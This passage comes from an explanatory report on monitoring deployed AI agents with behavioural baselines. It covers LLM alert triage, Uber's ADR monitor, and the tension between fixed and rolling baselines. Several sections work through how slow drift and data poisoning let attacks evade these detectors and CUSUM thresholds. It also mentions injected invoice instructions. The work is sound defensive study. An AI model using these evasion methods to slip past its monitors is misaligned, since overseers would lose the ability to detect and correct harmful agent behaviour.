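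Language models can also do the first check, with mixed results so far. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), models reviewed security alerts from two-day test runs that included legitimate surprises such as a reorganisation and a holiday. They closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts where they could see evidence of an attack. The system had detected 39 of 73 attacks before the review. Afterwards, 12 to 17 of those 39 had no alert left for a person to see.

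The system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) missed only 7 of 225 attacks among 1,247 alerts. It retrieved at least some relevant records before every decision it reached on an attack alert. In four of the seven misses, at least one search found nothing. The two experiments used different alerts, so they can't be compared directly, but the second suggests that an automatic reviewer needs good access to evidence before it can safely close an alert. A low miss rate also has to be judged alongside the number of alerts the system still sends to people.

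### Results from a deployed system

The most detailed field results come from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had monitored the company's AI agents for more than ten months and was processing over 10,000 runs a day. Software on employees' computers collects users' requests, the agents' reasoning and their tool calls from the agents' local records. A language model quickly screens each event and passes anything doubtful to a second stage, which can inspect the tool's source code, look up known kinds of attack and check company policies. ADR therefore relies more on declared rules and context than on a statistical record of past runs.

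Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks based on Uber's records. It detected 67% of the 42 malicious tasks and raised no false alarms on the 260 normal ones. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be just over 1%. At that rate, if 2% of runs were attacked, nearly half of the alerts would be false.

Most of ADR's known findings at Uber were errors, as defined here, rather than attacks. It found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that had inadvertently left the company's network. Uber then added a layer that blocks such leaks, with a precision of 97.2%. That figure covers only leaked credentials, so it does not measure how many of ADR's alerts about attacks are real. Li and colleagues used internal exercises and imitations of known attacks to test ADR's ability to trace attacks, but such tests cannot show how many real attacks it missed in daily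 use.

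## How can a baseline follow legitimate change without absorbing an attack?

An agent's normal behaviour changes as the company gains customers, revises its policies and updates its software, so its baseline has to change too. A fixed baseline keeps the same reference window until someone replaces it, so it raises more false alarms as the business changes. A rolling baseline adds each new day and drops the oldest. It follows changes in the business automatically, but any fault or attack in the new days also becomes part of the baseline.

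### A cost that rises 1% a day

Suppose the invoice agent's median cost starts at $0.12 and rises by 1% every working day. The company investigates when the median is at least 20% above the baseline. The table compares a fixed baseline of $0.12 with a rolling baseline, the median of the previous 14 working days.

| Day | Median cost | Above the fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Above the rolling baseline |
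|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $0.138 | 15% | $0.128 | 8% |
| 28 | $0.159 | 32% | $0.147 | 8% |
| 70 | $0.241 | 101% | $0.223 | 8% |

The company investigates on day 19 if it uses the fixed baseline, but never does if it uses the rolling one, because the middle of the rolling window is always seven and a half days old and the cost rises by less than 8% in that time. By day 70 the agent costs an extra $48 a day and still looks normal against the rolling baseline.

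A robust score doesn't solve this. On a logarithmic scale, ignoring noise, today's cost is 7.5 days' growth above the window's median, and the window's MAD is 3.5 days' growth. The score is therefore 7.5 / (1.4826 × 3.5), or about 1.4, for as long as the rise continues. It would be the same even if the cost rose by 5% a day, because faster growth increases the MAD in the same proportion as the distance from the median.

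A CUSUM chart would detect a score that stays above zero day after day and raise an alarm within about two weeks. But if an attacker raised the cost more slowly, by 0.1% a day, it would be only 0.75% above the rolling median. Since the agent's daily medians usually vary by about 6%, the score would be 0.12, less than the 0.25 that the CUSUM subtracts each day. After 250 working days the cost would have risen by 28%.

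The fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it keeps flagging legitimate change. If the cost is rising because suppliers are gradually switching to part-deliveries, the company gets an alarm on day 19 and every working day after that, even though the agent is working correctly.

Even a fixed baseline can miss slow changes. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots after 300 normal steps. A model predicted each next reading, and detectors compared its errors with those it had made during the normal steps. The detectors caught almost every case above a certain rate of corruption and almost none below it, though the corruption had only 700 steps to grow. They also missed corruption that swung back and forth, however large it was. At one level of corruption, a one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average, while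 the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. These robots have little in common with an invoice agent, but the last result applies to any agent that can do serious harm before a statistical detector has enough evidence.

### Evidence that the business has changed

To tell part-deliveries from an attack, the company needs records that the agent did not produce, such as orders, customer numbers, delivery logs, calendars and policy decisions. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* gives two examples from hospitals, where new treatment guidelines or different laboratory hardware can make a model's predictions fail. A hospital usually knows in advance when either change will happen.

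The records should account for the size of a change as well as its date. The invoice agent's median reaches nine calls only if about half of its invoices cover four deliveries. If the warehouse's log shows part-deliveries for only 30% of orders, the median should still be six, so if it is nine, something else must be adding calls.

An explanation for an anomaly is more convincing if someone wrote it down beforehand, because anomalies often coincide with unrelated changes that could be mistaken for their cause. If the purchasing department announces that part-deliveries will start on the first of the month and cover about 60% of orders, the company can check whether that happened. The source matters too. An email that appears to come from a supplier is weak evidence that the supplier has a new bank account, since a thief could have written it.

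Dividing a measure by the workload removes many false alarms. If the company wins new customers and the agent handles 600 invoices a day instead of 400, its daily cost rises from $48 to $72, but the cost per invoice stays at $0.12. For tool calls, a better measure is the number of calls beyond those the work requires. The invoice agent's work requires five calls plus one for each delivery.

The company should still monitor the totals, because an attacker who submits 40 fake invoices a day leaves the cost per invoice unchanged. The fakes would show up only as a gap between the number of invoices and the number of deliveries in the warehouse's log.

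Operators can compare an agent with similar agents on the same day. Suppose a sister company runs the same agent on the same model but does not accept part-deliveries. If both agents' costs rise by 20%, part-deliveries cannot be the whole explanation. If costs rise only at the company that accepts part-deliveries, a change in the model becomes less likely. Comparing agents that share a model, tools and suppliers is less useful, because almost any cause would affect them all.

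Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, proposes three tests for a change in an agent's behaviour:

- Does it coincide with a recorded deployment, configuration change or model update?
- Do the agent's other habits, such as the credentials it uses and the data it reads, stay the same?
- Does its use of processors, memory and the network stay within the usual range?

A change that fails all three tests is a high priority. A matching date is not enough to pass the first test. In one of Hirschberg's examples, an agent starts using a new access role two hours after its prompt was updated. Since a new prompt does not normally require a new role, someone should still investigate.

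The tests suit software changes better than business changes. The switch to part-deliveries involves no deployment, so it would fail the first test unless the company also logged purchasing decisions. Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, gives no figures for how often the tests are right.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Many American hospitals use a predictive model, the Epic Sepsis Model, to alert staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems. The table gives daily figures for all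 24 hospitals, relative to the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

A week after the first case, the total number of alerts would have looked normal against its baseline, but dividing by the number of patients showed that the share with an alert was already rising. By the third week, there were 43% more alerts despite 35% fewer patients.

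Wong and colleagues say that cancelling elective surgery could explain the higher share, because it left sicker patients in the hospitals. That would make the change legitimate. But the hospitals could not simply accept the new rate as normal, because nurses had to deal with the extra alerts, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis rather than COVID-19. The study did not test the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were right. A rolling two-week baseline would have absorbed the new rate within weeks without anyone checking this.

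*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a later study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, tested automatic updating. Its monitoring system checked for changes in patients' characteristics, routes of admission and laboratory tests, and did not need data on patients' outcomes. Updating the model whenever the system detected a change significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

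However, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI agents that help analyse tissue samples, cautions that this result does not validate continual updating without change control. It also cites evidence that correcting a model's probabilities can make them less accurate if people mistake one kind of change for another. The Toronto result also did not involve anyone trying to corrupt the data.

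### How an attacker can train the baseline

Poisoning means feeding a learning system examples that change what it learns. The attacker may not need access to the stored data, because anyone who can send the invoice agent an invoice adds a run to its baseline.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly an attacker can shift the baseline of a simple detector. The detector averages past observations and flags any new one more than a distance r from the average. The attacker keeps sending observations just inside this limit. The detector accepts each one as normal, and the average moves a little towards the behaviour the attacker wants it to accept.

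If each new observation has a weight of 1/100 in the average, an attacker can move the average by r/100 with each one, so moving it by r takes 100 observations and moving it by 5r takes 500. A detector that gives all past observations equal weight is much harder to poison, because each new observation counts for less as the total grows. Starting from 100 normal observations, the attacker would need about 14,700 more to move the average by 5r. But this detector also responds very slowly to legitimate change.

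Those figures assume that all the new data come from the attacker. If only 5% do, the normal observations that make up the rest pull the average back, and it settles after moving about 0.05r. Kloft and Laskov proved that capping the attacker's share of the data limits what poisoning can achieve, and their tests on real web traffic supported the result. The invoice company could therefore limit how much any one supplier contributes to the baseline.

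In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested a poisoning attack on a more complex detector, using traffic data from Abilene, a network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in data, to learn how traffic on the network's links normally rose and fell together. It flagged traffic that did not fit those patterns. Before flooding one route, the simulated attacker added irregular junk traffic to it so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

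Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. After a week in which junk traffic raised the volume on the route's links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. In a slower attack, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks a flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues defended a detector against poisoning by replacing principal component analysis with a method that extreme values distort less, much as an operator might use a median instead of a mean. The new detector withstood poisoning better and raised significantly fewer false alarms when poisoned. Such methods work best when most of the data are sound. Once an attack has affected eight of the 14 days in a rolling window, for example, the median comes from the affected days.

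Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to separate natural change from fake change. An attacker can use fake change to make a system adapt when nothing has happened, or to stop it from adapting when something has. Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 data streams, half of them artificial, with between one million and almost ten million records each. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the records wrong labels. In another they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial records, each group forming a consistent but false pattern.

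As the poisoning increased, five standard change detectors triggered updates at the wrong times, and with enough false patterns the classifier that relied on them did worse than random guessing. Korycki and Krawczyk's detector trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent records and raises an alarm when the trend in its errors changes. It gives less weight to records that look unlike the rest of their class, and it ignores values that look like noise. With this detector, the classifier's accuracy never fell sharply, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

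The detector cannot recognise an attacker's intent, so it relies on the assumption that natural change spreads through the data while an attack remains a small part of it. A patient attacker could break that assumption, and so could a legitimate change that affects only one small supplier. The tests also included no attack designed to defeat the new detector.

Attackers can also target stored reference data. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that retrains on a small store of old examples so that it doesn't forget them. When they changed the labels in the store, accuracy fell below 1%, which any operator would notice. When they instead hid a timing pattern in the stored examples, overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector missed 95% to 100% of attacks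 with that pattern. A company therefore cannot rely on overall accuracy to show that its reference data are sound.

None of these experiments involved agents built on language models. For those agents, researchers have mostly described the danger without measuring it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who gradually introduces biased phrasing into conversations with a public-facing agent. It recommends comparing current inputs with a trusted "golden" reference, a fixed baseline that someone has checked.

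### Rules for updating a baseline

The company can keep a fixed and a rolling baseline together, and their disagreements are informative:

- If both flag the agent's behaviour, the change is probably recent and sudden, like Tuesday's.
- If only the fixed baseline does, the change was slow, or it was sudden but has already filled the rolling window.
- If only the rolling baseline does, the agent may have gone back to an old habit. Once four delivery records per invoice are normal, an agent that suddenly fetches one again may be skipping checks.

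Some European operators have a legal reason to keep a fixed baseline. Under the EU's AI Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the original check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies at regular intervals, and comparing its behaviour with the baseline from the assessment. A two-week rolling baseline could not show how much the agent's behaviour had changed since the assessment.

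The rolling baseline can still update itself within limits. Suppose it may move at most 10% from the last version a person approved. The company investigates any cost 20% above the baseline, so the median cannot exceed 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 times the approved level, or about $0.158, without triggering an investigation. When the cost rises by 1% a day, the rolling baseline reaches its 10% limit on day 18.

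The reviewer then needs a way to judge the proposed baseline. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a procedure for updating the rules that filter an agent's requests and responses. Engineers edit a copy while the active rules stay the same. They test the copy on examples other than the ones that prompted the change, and an independent reviewer must approve each copy before it becomes active. The invoice company could also keep traces from past attacks and security exercises, and check that the proposed baseline still flags them. If the proposed baseline would no longer flag invoices with hidden instructions, the company should not accept nine calls as normal for every invoice.

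A company could tighten its baseline limits automatically but loosen them only after human review. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which proposes that agents turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, describes a similar rule for autonomy. The system can reduce an agent's autonomy without permission, but a person must authorise an increase. The paper warns that this safeguard can fail if the people authorising changes are complacent. Automatic tightening can also cause false alarms, for example when limits learned in a quiet August are still in place in September.

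Reviewers will sometimes approve a bad baseline, so the company needs to be able to restore an earlier one. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) suggests that a recoverable version of an agent can include its prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends recording everything deployed together in a release manifest, and treating a model change forced by the provider as a new release that needs new tests. If the company stores the behavioural baseline with each version, it can restore both together. If it learns on day 60 that an attack began on day 20, it can restore the baseline from day 19 and score all later runs against it, which may reveal other runs that the attacker affected.

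A baseline can also have an expiry date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving each agent's profile a period of validity that ends early if the agent gains new access, an important control is removed, or a new model could alter the behaviour already tested. Expiry forces a review even when no alarm has gone off, and these risky changes trigger one before they affect any statistics.

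After a release, the company can test whether the new version behaves differently by sending a random 10% of invoices to it and the rest to the old version. A new customer or the end of the month affects both versions equally, so a difference in cost must come from the release or from chance. If runs vary by the factor of 1.34 that Smékal found, the standard error of the difference is about 5% after one day and about 2% after five. A short trial can miss faults that appear only at month-end. An attack through the invoices would also affect both versions, so the comparison might not reveal it.

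Declared limits, such as a rule against sending bank details outside the company, offer the best protection against slow poisoning because past behaviour can't loosen them. But a declared limit allows everything below it. If the agent may release payments of up to $5,000, an attacker can request $4,900, and only a learned baseline would show that this supplier usually charges about $600. Declared limits also go out of date when the business changes, and an attacker who can edit the configuration can raise them. It therefore makes sense to use both, and to prevent the agent and the software that learns its baseline from changing the declared limits.

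### Do agents change too quickly to have a baseline?

Ben Naim (2026) argues in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data* that behavioural baselines cannot work for many agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs software in disposable units called pods. A baseline tool might need 24 hours of observation, but a pod might last only four hours before Kubernetes replaces it. If the tool starts again with every pod, it never finishes learning and cannot tell an attack from any other unfamiliar event. New models, prompts and tools add to the problem because each can change what is normal.

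Ben Naim is also an executive at ARMO, and the article promotes ARMO's product as the solution. Yet that product uses a learned baseline too. It attaches the baseline to the Deployment, the lasting definition from which Kubernetes creates pods, so each new pod inherits the history of earlier ones. Hirschberg, writing nine days later, says this eliminates the problem of unfinished learning. The article's argument is therefore a good one against a separate baseline for each pod, but not against one for each agent or task. Ben Naim also claims that the product can detect attacks from the first moments of a new Deployment, but the article's example depends on weeks of history, which a new Deployment would not have.

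The objection is stronger when the agent itself changes often. When Solomon and colleagues gave their travel agents a single new tool, most normal runs set off the detector. If the invoice company released a new version every week, each version would produce 2,000 runs but only five daily medians, far too few to set daily limits. The company would have to rely on trial periods, declared limits and checks of individual runs.

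Keeping a separate baseline for each task reduces relearning. If a release changes only how the agent answers suppliers' questions, the baseline for matching invoices may still be valid, and the company can check this on a few hundred runs. Separate baselines don't help with rare tasks. With weekly releases, a task that comes up ten times a week would produce only ten runs per version, so its baseline would have to be mostly declared rather than learned.

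A new agent has no history, but its owner can write a declared baseline before the first run. A clerk can approve the agent's payments while the company builds the learned baseline. Before the company relies on it, someone should read a sample of the runs, in case a fault or attack was present from the start.
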